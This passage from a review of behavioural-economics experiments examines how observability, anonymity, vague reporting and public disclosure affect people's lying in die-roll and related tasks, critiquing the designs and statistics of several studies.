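But the mind game does not remove the image cost. Participants still handed in a report and collected their own cash, so the experimenters knew who had claimed the prize. At $50, about two in three of those claims were false, which makes a claim more suspicious than in the cheating game. The model with γ and ρ therefore predicts more lying in the mind game only if participants in the cheating game thought the experimenter might discover the roll. The comparison mainly measures the fear that a lie could be proved, which may include fear of punishment as well as shame.

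The mind game may also make lying feel less like lying. Someone who rolls a 4 can half-believe that 4 was the number they had in mind. Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that this could explain more lying overall, but argue that it cannot explain why lying starts to increase with the prize. But it could if self-deception lowered some people's internal cost of lying from more than $50 to between $1 and $50. Those people would not lie for any prize in the cheating game but would lie for the larger ones in the mind game.

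People do not always lie more when they are certain that nobody can check. Kajackaite and Gneezy mention a 2014 telephone experiment by Abeler and others, in which a representative sample of Germans tossed coins at home and reported the results. Lies obviously could not be detected, yet hardly anyone cheated. Kajackaite and Gneezy do not resolve the discrepancy.

Men also claimed the prize more often than women, by about 10 percentage points in the cheating games and about 6 in the mind games. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that the risk of exposure holds women back more than men. If so, women are already cautious when exposure is only possible, and certain exposure would mostly change men's behaviour, which would fit the German survey. But the difference between the two gender gaps is within the margin of error, so this is weak support.

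### Observing some of the draws

Participants in these experiments probably held different beliefs about whether the experimenter would learn the draw, and nobody measured those beliefs. *Honesty & Observability* (Lopez, 2024) describes a registered experiment at Florida State University that tells participants the probability instead. The plan is for 900 participants, with the experimenter able to see 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the draws.

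The method needs no computer. Each participant gets a random folder of ten envelopes, opens one in private, puts it back and writes down a number from 1 to 10. A second experimenter then pays according to that number. The envelopes in an ordinary folder hold the numbers 1 to 10, while those in an "observable" folder all hold the same number. The experimenter notes which folder each person received, and so knows the draw from an observable folder without watching it. Participants know how many folders are of each kind but not which kind they have.

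If *q* is the stated chance of observation, a lie costs γ with probability *q*, and otherwise only the cost of suspicion. In the fair-coin example with γ = 4, the threshold *t*\* below which people lie then satisfies

*t*\*² + 10*t*\* = 40 × (1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0, 20%, 50% and 100%, the shares of unlucky participants who lie are 31%, 25%, 17% and zero, so in this example lying falls almost linearly as the chance of observation rises. If participants instead treated any real chance of exposure as almost as bad as certain exposure, most of the fall would come by 20%. Lopez planned for this possibility by running the 0%, 50% and 100% conditions first, then adding 20% if the half-observed group behaved like the fully observed one, and 80% if it behaved like the unobserved one.

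The experiment was designed mainly to test the intermediate conditions, but no results for them have been published. In *Honesty & Observability*, a student poster from the project, Brown, Engelhard and colleagues report very little lying when the experimenter could see every draw, and most of the few lies turned low numbers into high ones. Data for the 20% and 50% conditions were still to come. They also found that most participants at first did not understand that the experimenter could observe draws, so they rewrote the survey. Every experiment in this section depends on participants understanding what the experimenter can observe, but few papers report checking this.

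A second poster, *Honesty and Observability* (Voit, Butler and Lopez), likewise reports that lying seems lower at 100% than at 0%, on preliminary data. It also describes a further treatment in which every folder contains one common number. Reporting that number can never expose a lie, so the treatment would show whether people give up some money to lie safely. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) gives reason to expect that they would. In its repeated market game, players could tell some lies that the other side would later detect and others that it could not. Once reputation was at stake, players replaced detectable lies with deniable ones, so a fall in detectable lies does not always mean that people are lying less.

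### When the person lied to learns the truth

In the experiments discussed so far, the experimenter is the audience. In a sender-receiver game, the audience can also be the victim. One player knows which of two options is better for the other player and sends them a message about it, which may be false. The experimenter sees the lie in any case. If the receiver is told the truth afterwards, they learn of the lie too, but what the experimenter knows doesn't change.

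Greenberg, Smeets and Zhurakhovska (2015), in *Promoting Truthful Communication Through Ex-Post Disclosure*, found that senders lied less if both sides knew that the receiver would learn the truth. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles (2019), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Endogenous Ex-Post Information Acquisition*, found almost no difference. In their game, one option paid each player £10 and the other paid the sender £14 and the receiver £6. Of the 43 senders whose receivers never learned the truth, 26% lied, compared with 23% of the 39 whose receivers always learned it, even though these receivers could also write back. Some who had been deceived sent angry or sarcastic messages.

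These groups are too small to rule out a substantial effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall in lying of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 15. In a further condition, receivers could pay £1 to learn the truth. Of the 18 senders who expected their receiver to pay, 4 had lied, compared with 9 of the 21 who did not expect this. The difference suggests shame, but it could easily be due to chance. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles also asked senders about their expectations only after they had sent their messages, when liars had a motive to believe that nobody would check.

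The image model also predicts the null result. A computer paired the players at separate terminals, so a receiver could learn that the sender had lied but had no obvious way to tell which person in the room the sender was. A drop in lying like the one Greenberg and colleagues found requires either that the receiver can recognise the sender or that the sender dislikes being caught even when the receiver can't recognise them.

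Other evidence on telling the victim is mixed. Van de Ven and Villeval (2014), in *Dishonesty under Scrutiny*, let an observer reveal the sender's lie to the receiver, and lying did not change. In an experiment by Behnk and colleagues (2014), which Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles describe, senders sometimes lied less when the receiver had an even chance of learning both players' payoffs than when the receiver was certain to learn them. This is hard to explain if reluctance to lie simply rises with the chance of exposure. Witnesses' ability to act on what they know may matter more than whether they know it. Nieper, Beersma and colleagues (2025), in *When and why does observability increase honesty*, conclude that observers make people more honest when the observers can gossip to others who matter to the person observed.

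### Why a visible draw cannot replace anonymity

If the audience knows both the person and the draw, a liar bears both the internal cost *t* and the full γ, so the experimenter learns only whether their sum is larger than the gain. For this reason, Khalmetski and Sliwka treat the image loss from certain exposure as part of the fixed cost of lying. Suppose lying pays 4. People with *t* spread evenly between 0 and 10 and γ = 4 would all tell the truth, and so would people with *t* spread evenly between 4 and 14 who don't care about their image. Under anonymity, 40% of the unlucky participants in the first population would lie, and nobody in the second would.

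Comparing visible with hidden draws works better, because only people who care about exposure should react. Crede and von Bieberstein's result is strong evidence that many do. But the comparison measures the effect of losing the benefit of the doubt, which participants keep in the ordinary die-roll task. To estimate how much of the honesty in that task comes from concern about suspicion, an experimenter would have to estimate γ from the reaction to exposure and multiply it by the share of high reports that are false. This assumes that damage to a person's image is proportional to the probability that they lied, so that a 25% suspicion hurts a quarter as much as proof. If people mainly fear proof, as the mind game suggests, the calculation overstates the role of image in the ordinary task.

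Exposing the draw also introduces a fear of punishment, which hiding it mostly prevents because nobody can punish a lie they cannot prove. Hiding the person as well as the draw avoids both problems, provided participants believe the procedure.

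## Hiding the reporter from the experimenter

In the ordinary Zurich sessions, a report could be linked to the participant in several ways. The participant typed it into a computer, the experimenters paid the reported amount in cash together with the earnings from the preceding experiment, and the data included names, which is how the experimenters found the 111 people who had taken part twice. To hide the reporter, an experimenter has to remove all of these links and let participants see that they are gone.

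### The envelope procedure

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi hid the reporter from the experimenter by replacing the typed report with coins. The computer screens only explained the task. The table lists each step and the worry it addresses.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The experimenter offers a box of envelopes to one participant after another, and each picks one. It holds five one-franc coins and an empty second envelope. | The suspicion that an envelope bears a hidden mark |
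| The participant rolls the die in private and takes out the coins earned. | A cashier or payment record that would reveal the claim |
| The participant seals the remaining coins in the second envelope. | Anyone seeing how many coins are left |
| The participant drops the sealed envelope into a box at the door. | The experimenter linking an envelope to a desk |
| The experimenters prepare the coins and envelopes so that they give nothing away by sound. | Anyone hearing how many coins a person takes or returns |
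| The experimenters invite only people who have never done the task. | Repeat participants, whom nobody could identify afterwards |

A participant who claims a 3 takes three coins and returns two. Someone who claims a 5 returns an empty envelope, and someone who admits to rolling a 6 returns all five coins. The experimenters can therefore count how many people made each report but cannot tell who made which.

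In the identified version, participants do the same things but leave the sealed envelope on their desk, so the experimenters can collect the envelopes afterwards and match each one to the person who sat there. Half of the participants in these sessions did each version, which balanced their experiences in the preceding experiment across the two versions.

The rule about repeat participants matters because people claimed 5 francs far more often the second time they did the ordinary task. If one in ten of the anonymous participants had been returning, that alone would have raised the group's share of fives by about 2 percentage points, and the experimenters could not have detected it without names. Anonymity also prevents the experimenters from linking reports to anything else they know about a person, so they can compare groups but not individuals.

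### The result in Zurich

| Payment claimed (francs) | Share if everyone were honest | Identified (140 people) | Anonymous (137 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 29.3% | 32.9% |

The two groups behaved almost identically. A Fisher exact test, which compares the whole distributions, gives p = 0.969, so nearly every random division of the same reports into two groups would produce at least as large a difference. The average payment was 3.42 francs in both groups, and at least about a quarter of the participants in each must have lied. Samples of this size can still miss a sizeable effect, as the section on sample size explains.

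Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe this result differently in three places. In the introduction, they write that lying increases slightly under the double-anonymous procedure. In the results section, they report no significant difference. In the discussion, they mention a "modest decline in deception". Only the results section matches the numbers. The other two descriptions may both come from the last two rows of the table, since a rise in fives looks like more lying and a fall in fours looks like less disguise.

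Image models predict a larger shift from fours to fives than this. An anonymous liar has no reason to hide a lie by claiming 4 francs instead of 5, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi reasoned that partial lying should disappear. Yet 24% of the anonymous participants claimed 4 francs, significantly more than the 17% expected from honest reporting.

Newcomers' guesses about other people's claims make this more puzzling. The guesses implied that about 40% of the fives were false but hardly any of the fours. A liar who shares these beliefs gains about 0.4γ in image by claiming a 4 instead of a 5 and loses one franc, so claiming a 4 is worthwhile if γ is above about 2.5 francs. Without an audience, every such liar should claim a 5. About 12% of the identified participants must have claimed a 4 falsely. If they had all done so to impress the experimenter, the share of fours would have fallen by about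 12 points under anonymity, but it fell by 4.5.

Some reasons for claiming a 4 do not depend on the experimenter. One is a dislike of greed, and the version without a die showed some sign of this.

Another possible reason is the extra roll for checking the die, since the envelope instructions were similar to the ordinary ones. If everyone had reported the better of two rolls, 25% would have claimed a 4 and 31% a 5, and the average payment would have been 3.47 francs. The anonymous participants came close to all three figures. They can't all have followed this rule, because about 7% claimed no payment and the rule would produce under 3%. Other mixtures of honest people and liars also fit. But people who report a number that really came up can justify it to themselves, whether or not they have an audience.

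### The shredder and the self-image explanation

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, used a cruder procedure to hide what participants had done. They gave people a test and paid them for each correct answer. In one condition, the experimenter checked the answers. In others, participants marked their own sheets, and the experimenter could detect cheating more easily in some of these conditions than in others. In the most private condition, participants shredded all the evidence and took the money they claimed. On average, people claimed about 10% more correct answers when they could cheat, and nobody claimed to have solved every question.

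Shredding the answers prevents anyone from proving a lie, but it doesn't hide what a participant claims. Letting participants take their own payment, as in the envelope procedure, hides the claim itself. Experiments that use a test instead of a die roll also need a comparison group whose answers somebody checks, because the distribution of honest scores, unlike that of honest die rolls, isn't known in advance.

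Mazar and colleagues concluded that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi saw their own result as support for this view and argued that people care little about how the experimenter judges them.

This line of work has since become somewhat less credible. The 2008 paper also reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment in many laboratories and did not find the effect. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a separate paper on dishonesty that Mazar and Ariely had co-written with others, after the Data Colada blog published evidence that its field data had been fabricated. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. The envelope result does not depend on any of this, but the shredding study now provides weaker independent support for it.

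*The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying* (Bašić and Quercia, 2020), the study whose observers distrusted people with high reports, also tested the self-image explanation more directly. While reporting a private die roll, 189 students in Bonn saw live video of their own face on the screen, and 188 others saw a muted recording of a newsreader. The average report was 4.62 in the first group and 4.70 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the live video made people think about themselves only slightly more. When they completed open-ended sentences afterwards, 46% of their answers were about themselves, against 43% in the other group. The test is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that people stay honest to preserve their self-image.

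### Varying the draw and the reporter in one study

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi kept every draw private and changed only whether they could trace the report. In *Observability and lying*, Fries, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Parra separately varied how much of the draw and how much of the report they could observe. People cheated less when the draw was more observable, but making the reports more anonymous did not change the average report.

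The anonymity finding is about averages, which can hide changes in the pattern of reports, like the shift from fours to fives in Zurich. Liars who stop disguising their lies under anonymity raise the average, but only slightly if there are few of them. An unchanged average is therefore weaker evidence against such a change than against the prediction that many more people will lie when nobody can trace their reports.

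After their mind games, Kajackaite and Gneezy suggested that the risk of exposure restrains women more than men. In *Observability and lying*, they and their co-authors expected women and men to respond differently, but both reacted alike to changes in the visibility of the draw and of the report. In the German household survey, men showed the stronger aversion to observable lies. Because the results of these three studies differ, there is little reason to expect anonymity to affect women and men differently.

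Citations of this study can mislead because its two halves support different conclusions. Bašić and Quercia list it among the studies showing that concern for social image drives lying, and they add that such studies commonly let the experimenter see both the draw and the report. The results for the visible draw support that listing, but the anonymity half, taken alone, would suggest the opposite.

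### Why hiding the reporter may change so little

The simplest explanation is that participants do not mind if the experimenter thinks they are probably lying. In the model, this means γ is close to zero when the experimenter is the audience, and internal costs explain the honesty that remains in the ordinary die-roll task. But if γ were zero, making the draw visible would not reduce lying unless people feared punishment. The two findings of Fries and co-authors are easier to reconcile if people care a lot about proof and little about suspicion. An experimenter who sees only the report can suspect a lie but never prove it, so hiding the reporter would remove only a suspicion that hardly bothered anyone.

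Another possibility is that people do care how they look, but don't think of the experimenter as somebody who judges them. Chen and Dufwenberg (2024), in *Cheating with Externalities and a Regular Audience*, point out that research on this task typically treats the experimenter as a relevant audience, whereas most other laboratory research does not. They registered an experiment that adds a regular audience and tests whether it still matters that the experimenter can see the die.

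Evidence from Bašić and Quercia suggests that the experimenter can become an audience if participants are made to notice them. In their second experiment, each participant joined a one-to-one video call with the experimenter, rolled a virtual die in private and reported the result by chat. All participants knew that the experimenter was watching them throughout but could not see the roll. Those who saw the experimenter on their screen overreported significantly less than those who saw themselves.

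The experimenter knew the same things in both versions of the call, so the model in which image depends only on the audience's belief predicts no difference between them. To explain the result, γ would have to vary with how present the audience feels. In that case, an anonymity experiment measures γ only under its own conditions. γ may have been small in the ordinary Zurich task because the experimenters stayed out of the room.

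The same conclusion follows from their first experiment, where another participant watched the reporter's face and screen by live video but could not see the die. Reports averaged 4.34, compared with 4.70 in the group that watched the newsreader (p = 0.038). Since honest reports would average 3.5, overreporting was about 30% lower. People therefore react to being observed even when nobody can prove that they lied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they care only about proof, at least when the observer is another participant.

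The identified participants may also have felt nearly anonymous already. In the Zurich envelope sessions, no participant had to face someone who knew their claim, and many may not have expected anyone to match envelopes to desks. The ordinary task gave them slightly less privacy because the experimenters handed over the money themselves.

Such doubts could greatly shrink the effect of anonymity. In the two-outcome example with γ = 4, anonymity raised the share of high reports by about 5 percentage points. If identified participants think there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will link a report to them, their expected image cost is a quarter as large, which is the same as setting γ to 1. The threshold *t*\* then rises from 3.06 to 3.73, and about 69% of identified reports are high, compared with 70% under anonymity. An experiment of the usual size could not detect this 1.4-point effect.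 The effect would shrink further if anonymous participants suspected a trick.

These explanations have different implications outside the laboratory. If people do not care what others suspect, hiding names on tax returns or expense claims should not increase false reports. If they do care, but did not see the experimenter as a judge or did not expect to be traced, anonymity could matter a lot when the audience is a manager or a neighbour. For the ordinary die-roll task, all the explanations imply that the experimenter's opinion of individual participants explains little of their honesty.

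Even if the procedure hid each reporter perfectly, participants could still care about how the experimenter judges the group as a whole, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi acknowledge. The experimenter who opens the box still learns how many envelopes are empty, so a student who does not want Zurich students to look dishonest has a reason to return some coins. This motive would be mistaken for private guilt in a comparison of anonymous and identified participants, because it restrains both groups.

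Both null results also come from tasks in which each participant could report only a single number. Sun and Papadokonstantaki found that anonymity changed what people reported in an online experiment that also allowed vague reports.

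## An online test with screen names and vague reports

Sun and Papadokonstantaki used the internet instead of envelopes to hide reporters' identities, and they also let people name several numbers at once. Their participants, 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis, joined a Zoom call for about half an hour, listened to the instructions and then filled in a web survey.

### Two tasks and three groups

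In each task, the participant saw a random whole number from 1 to 10 and then reported it by clicking boxes. In the single-number task, they could click only one box. Each point paid $0.50, so a report of 10 earned $5. In the vague task, they could click as many boxes as they liked. The experimenters explained that clicking several boxes meant reporting that the draw was one of those numbers. The computer then picked one of the clicked numbers at random and paid for that one. Everyone did both tasks once, in random order and with a new draw each time, and received $2 for taking part.

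Each student belonged to one of three groups.

| Group | People | Sessions | Source of the draw | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified, private draw | 79 | 10 | Google's random-number page | 2020 and 2022 |
| Anonymous, private draw | 55 | 6 | Google's random-number page | April 2023 |
| Anonymous, recorded draw | 97 | 8 | The survey software | 2020 and 2022 |

In the recorded-draw group, the software saved each number, so the experimenters could see every lie but not who had told it.

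Identified participants turned their cameras on while the experimenter took attendance from a list of names. The survey then asked for their name and student ID, and the experimenters emailed them a gift card.

Anonymous participants kept their cameras off. Each made up a screen name of at least eight characters, and the experimenters set the survey platform not to collect internet addresses or locations. At the end, the survey showed the screen name and the amount earned, with a link to a separate form for contact details. A member of the economics department's staff, who had no access to the reports, used these details to pass on the gift code. The experimenters had the screen names and reports, but only the staff member had real names.

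This arrangement has a small gap, because anyone who learns the value of a gift card can infer something about the reports behind it. A total of $12, for example, means that both tasks paid the maximum. Participants also had to rely more on trust than those in Zurich, who could pick and seal their own envelopes. Students on Zoom had only the experimenter's word about what the survey platform collected, though every group heard that the laboratory never deceives participants.

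### Reports of a single number

The table gives the average report in each group, counting a vague report as the mean of the numbers the person clicked. Honest single-number reports would average 5.5.

| Group | Single-number task | Vague task | Gave a vague report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified, private draw | 7.00 | 8.28 | 75% |
| Anonymous, private draw | 8.16 | 8.49 | 51% |
| Anonymous, recorded draw | 7.62 | 8.13 | 48% |

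When the draw was private, anonymous participants reported 1.16 points more than identified ones (p = 0.017), which earned them 58 cents more. If the p-value comes from an ordinary t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 2.1 points.

When the software recorded the draw, anonymous participants averaged only 0.62 points more than the identified group, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.185). The two anonymous groups differed from each other by 0.54 points, which could also be chance, and the model predicts no difference between them. These results therefore don't show that anonymity matters only when the draw is private. Together, the anonymous groups averaged 7.82, about 0.8 points above the identified group (p ≈ 0.05).

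The recorded-draw group is also a weak test of how people feel about leaving proof of an untraceable lie. Students were told that the computer would draw a number but not that anyone would see it, so those who didn't think about what the software stored would have behaved as if the draw were private. When Crede and von Bieberstein told identified participants that the computer would save their roll, lying almost disappeared.

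The source of the draw may also matter because Google's page has a button that generates a new number, while the survey software offered no second draw. The experimenters asked people not to press the button, but nothing stopped them. People who pressed it once and reported the higher of the two numbers would average 7.15, close to the identified group's 7.00.

Because the software saved the draws, Sun and Papadokonstantaki could count the lies in the recorded-draw group. In the single-number task, 42 of the 97 participants lied. The published averages imply that 41 of them claimed a 10 and one claimed an 8, so there was almost no partial lying. The model predicts this under anonymity. The result differs from the one in Zurich, where the extra rolls may have given anonymous participants an excuse for claiming a 4.

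Sun and Papadokonstantaki ran four single-sex sessions with 64 people in total, so they could compare men and women even though the reports were anonymous. Men and women lied about equally often (34% and 31%), and the reports of identified men and women did not differ reliably either.

### Holding the image cost constant

In the comparisons so far, the experimenters changed whether participants were anonymous and kept the task the same. Sun and Papadokonstantaki also ran the reverse comparison, keeping participants anonymous and changing what they could report, which shows how vagueness affects private guilt.

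This would be hard to learn from identified participants. Suppose one draws a 6 and reports {6, 9, 10}, meaning "6, 9 or 10". The image cost depends on how the audience interprets this answer, and the model allows several possibilities. If γ is above 4.5, everyone might report all ten numbers because the audience would assume any more specific answer was a lie. Sun and Papadokonstantaki compare this to politicians who all give the same empty reply to a sensitive question. Or everyone might report an unbroken run of numbers ending in 10, and the audience might distrust anything else. So if identified people lied less once they could be vague, the experimenters could not tell whether vagueness had eased their guilt or improved their image. For anonymous people, the image cost is constant, so a change in lying must come from the money or the internal cost.

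Someone who draws a 6 and wants to avoid a false statement must include 6 in the report, but can add higher numbers to raise the average. Adding 10 raises it from 6 to 8, and adding 9 as well raises it to 8.33. Adding 8 too would lower it to 8.25, because 8 is below the current average. The highest-paying true report is therefore {6, 9, 10}. The same procedure works for any draw.

| Draw | Best true report | Its average | Gain from falsely claiming 10, single numbers only | Gain from falsely claiming 10, vague reports possible |
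|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {2, 8, 9, 10} | 7.25 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 4 | {4, 8, 9, 10} | 7.75 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 6 | {6, 9, 10} | 8.33 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 8 | {8, 10} | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Anonymous people who draw a 6 and have an internal cost between 1.67 and 4 points should therefore lie in the single-number task and tell the truth in the vague one. No one who draws a 6 should do the reverse. If internal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, as in the earlier examples, the share of liars across all draws should fall from 45% in the single-number task to 17% in the vague one.

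In the recorded-draw group, it fell from 43.3% to 30.9%. It started close to the figure in the example but fell less than half as far. Many of the liars evidently felt so little guilt that a dollar or less was enough to make them lie. Of the 97 participants, 26 lied in both tasks, and all 26 claimed a 10 in the single-number task.

Another 51 people told the truth both times. Sixteen lied in the single-number task but not in the vague one, and Sun and Papadokonstantaki read them as people with a moderate internal cost of lying. Some of them may instead have had luckier draws in the vague task. The group's averages imply draws of about 4.9 in the single-number task and about 7.2 in the vague one, so they had less to gain from lying the second time. The remaining four lied only in the vague task. They seem to have drawn about 8.75 on average in the single-number task, so they had little to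 gain from lying there.

This kind of luck should cancel out across the whole group because the two draws were independent. The net fall of 12 liars is therefore a fairer measure of the effect than the 16 who stopped lying. If the vague option made no difference, a split as uneven as 16 people stopping and 4 starting would occur about once in 85 experiments.

People who avoided a false statement were not necessarily candid. The average report rose from 7.62 to 8.13 even though fewer people lied. Of the 67 people who told the truth in the vague task, 37 either gave the best true report or paired their draw with a 10. (The paper's text gives the second average as 8.282, which is the identified group's average. The 8.132 in its summary table must be right, because 8.282 would require four participants to have averaged more than 13 on a scale that ends at 10.)

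However, 16 of the 67 reported their exact draw even though it was below 10. Someone who did this with a 6 gave up $1.17 on average compared with reporting {6, 9, 10}, and received no credit from anyone. A cost that applies only to false statements cannot explain this. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that some people's moral standards include giving the most accurate answer, not just a technically true one. This is also an internal cost in this report's terms, but the model leaves it out.

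### Vagueness when the experimenter knows the name

About 75% of identified participants gave a vague report, compared with about half of the anonymous participants. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Sun and Papadokonstantaki also report that identified participants' vague reports were longer, averaging 2.81 numbers against 2.10 in the recorded-draw group and 2.05 in the other anonymous group. These averages seem to count every single-number answer as a report of length one, since they correspond to whole numbers of clicks only if those answers are included. For vague reports alone, the averages are about 3.4, 3.3 and 3.1 respectively. So most of the difference in length is because more identified participants chose to be vague, rather than because their vague reports contained more numbers.

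The two groups may also have given different kinds of vague reports. Among identified participants, 29 of the 59 vague reports (49%) were unbroken runs, such as every number from 6 to 10, compared with about 37% in the recorded-draw group. Obvious attempts to raise the payment were rarer among identified participants. Their vague reports included 21 (36%) that were either pairs or looked like the best true report for someone who had drawn the lowest number in them, compared with 25 of 47 (53%) in the recorded-draw group. Neither difference is clearly beyond chance.

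Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that identified people avoid answers that look calculated. A report of {6, 9, 10} makes it almost obvious that the draw was a 6 and that the other two numbers were added to raise the payment. A report of every number from 6 to 10 looks more like ordinary vagueness and costs only a third of a point, or 17 cents.

People may also prefer a vague report to a bare 10, which is the most suspicious answer in the single-number task. In the recorded-draw group, 27 of the 97 participants falsely reported a bare 10 even though they could have been vague. Only 20 of the 79 identified participants gave a single number, and some of those reports must have been true. But a vague report can also be a lie, as when someone who drew a 2 reports every number from 6 to 10. The experimenters did not know what identified participants had drawn, so they cannot say how many of the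 vague reports were lies.

Vague answers protect a person's image only if the audience does not see through them, and there is some evidence that audiences don't. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters studied a game in which a leader knows the value of a joint project and sends a message to a follower. When messages had to be precise, leaders often exaggerated an intermediate value. When messages could be vague, leaders sent vague ones in those cases instead, and followers did not seem to notice what the leaders were hiding.

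The vague option raised the average report by 1.28 points among identified participants, but by only 0.33 and 0.51 in the anonymous groups. This shrank the difference between identified and anonymous participants with a private draw from 1.16 points to 0.21. An experimenter who allowed only vague reports would have seen almost no effect of anonymity on the averages, even though identified people were choosing their words differently.

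Average earnings in the vague task are also a poor measure of honesty, because a group in which everyone gave the best true report would average 8.30, almost exactly what the identified participants earned.

### Dates, cameras and the choice of sessions

The 1.16-point difference between identified and anonymous participants is the main evidence that anonymity changed what people reported. It has several weaknesses, the most serious of which is timing. Every anonymous session with a private draw took place in April 2023, while the identified sessions took place between August and October 2020 and in September 2022.

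Reports rose over that period even when the condition stayed the same. In an early poster from Sun and Papadokonstantaki's project, which covers only the 2020 sessions, identified participants averaged 6.56 and anonymous participants with a recorded draw averaged 6.79. Combined with the final averages, these figures imply means of about 7.4 and 8.0 for the participants who came in 2022. The increases of about 0.8 and 1.3 points are roughly as large as the anonymity effect.

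If we compare the April 2023 group only with the identified participants from September 2022, the difference falls from 1.16 to about 0.8 points. With only 43 people in the earlier group, chance could easily produce a difference that size. The recorded-draw participants from September 2022 reported almost as much as the April 2023 group, so the apparent effect of recording the draw may come entirely from the difference in dates.

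Sun and Papadokonstantaki checked whether people lied more often in 2022 than in 2020 and found no significant difference. But they could count lies only in the recorded-draw group, where 12 of 33 people lied in 2020 and 30 of 64 in 2022. With groups that small, they could detect only a large change.

The experimenters also did not assign students to the identified and recorded-draw groups at random. Students chose their own time slots, and they used the anonymous version in the larger sessions. The average session had about 8 people in the identified group, 9 in the anonymous group with a private draw and 12 in the recorded-draw group. If students who prefer popular slots also lie more, that difference would look like an effect of anonymity.

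Another problem is that several things changed along with identity. According to slides by Sun and Papadokonstantaki, identified participants gave a real name and student ID, had their video on and received payment by email. The camera alone could have had a sizeable effect. In Bašić and Quercia's video-call experiment, reports averaged 4.40 when participants saw themselves on the screen and 3.99 when they saw the experimenter (p = 0.021). That difference is 8% of the distance between the lowest and highest report, compared with 13% for Sun and Papadokonstantaki's anonymity effect.

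Anonymous participants also heard a different script, in which the experimenter said that anonymity was a crucial part of the research and apologised for the inconvenient payment procedure. Participants might have taken the remark about anonymity as a sign that the experimenters expected some people to lie, and the apology might have made them feel entitled to a little extra money.

The comparison between single-number and vague reports avoids all these problems because the same people did both tasks in the same session. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that vagueness reduces false statements than that anonymity raises reports.

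### Why the result differs from Zurich

The first public version of the paper, dated December 2022, included only the identified and recorded-draw groups. Sun and Papadokonstantaki had then found no significant effect of anonymity on average reports, and they noted that *Observability and lying* had found none either. They suggested that their sample was too small and that a single average may be too crude to show an effect that appears in the form of people's reports. Four months later, they ran the anonymous sessions with a private draw. Adding that group made sense because the original comparison had changed both whether participants were identified and whether the draw was visible, but the significant result still came from a second attempt.

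Their explanation fits their own data better than it fits the envelope sessions. In Zurich, the groups were larger, and both the average report and the whole distribution barely changed. The explanation does add that if identified people protect their image mainly by choosing their words, the die-roll task gave them little opportunity to do so. But Sun and Papadokonstantaki later found their largest difference in single-number reports.

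The anonymous online group reported unusually high numbers. On a scale from −1 to +1, where honest reporting averages 0, it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the identified online group and about 0.37 for each Zurich group. The identified online participants may have felt more exposed than those in Zurich, since they had shown their face and typed in their name, while the identified participants in Zurich had only left an envelope on a desk. But if that alone explained the results, the identified online group should have reported unusually low numbers, and its average was close to Zurich's. Being alone at home with the camera off may make lying easier, although Germans who tossed coins at home for a telephone survey hardly cheated at all. Comparisons between students in different countries, more than a decade apart, cannot establish why the results differed.

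The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a true effect between about 0.2 and 0.6 points on the ten-number scale would fit both. The Zurich data are compatible with an effect of up to about 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest report, or about 0.6 points, and the online data with any effect above about 0.2 points.

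## Revealing the reporter to other people

In the envelope and screen-name experiments, the experimenter was the only audience, and participants may not see the experimenter as someone who judges them. They may care more about the opinions of other participants, whom they could run into on campus. To test this, researchers hold the experimenter's knowledge constant and vary whether other participants can tell who made a report.

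### Claims shown next to a photograph

Some institutions already rely on this kind of exposure. Members of a small peer-to-peer insurance pool can see how much each of them claims, and Norway makes people's incomes and tax payments public. Such disclosure does not reveal whether anyone lied. In *To claim or not to claim*, Schitter, Fleiß and Palan (2017) tested whether it still makes people more honest, in an experiment with 318 students in Graz and Innsbruck.

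The experimenters photographed every participant on arrival, whether or not anyone else would see the picture. Each participant then found a sealed envelope on their desk and read that it held between 0 and 100 cents, in steps of 10. They could keep this money and were entitled to one euro in total, so they typed in a claim for the rest, which the experimenters paid without checking. A person who found 30 cents, for example, was due another 70. The amount in the envelope is the draw, and the claim is the report. Without telling participants, the experimenters had put either 30 or 70 cents in every envelope, so they could tell which claims were false.

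In the public conditions, participants knew before they made a claim that the three other members of their group would see their photo next to it. The group never learned what had been in the envelope. In the anonymous conditions, no participant saw anyone else's claim. The experimenters had the same information in both cases.

| Claim | Anonymous (158 people) | Public (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
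| A full euro | 29.1% | 13.8% |
| Too much, but less than a euro | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| The correct amount | 46.8% | 53.1% |
| Too little | 6.3% | 8.1% |

Making reports public halved the share of people who claimed a full euro (p = 0.001). Smaller overclaims rose by 7 points, but in groups of this size that could be chance. Overall, 47% of people overclaimed in the anonymous conditions and 39% in the public ones. That difference is not significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The experiment therefore shows clearly that people told fewer full lies when reports were public, but not that fewer people lied.

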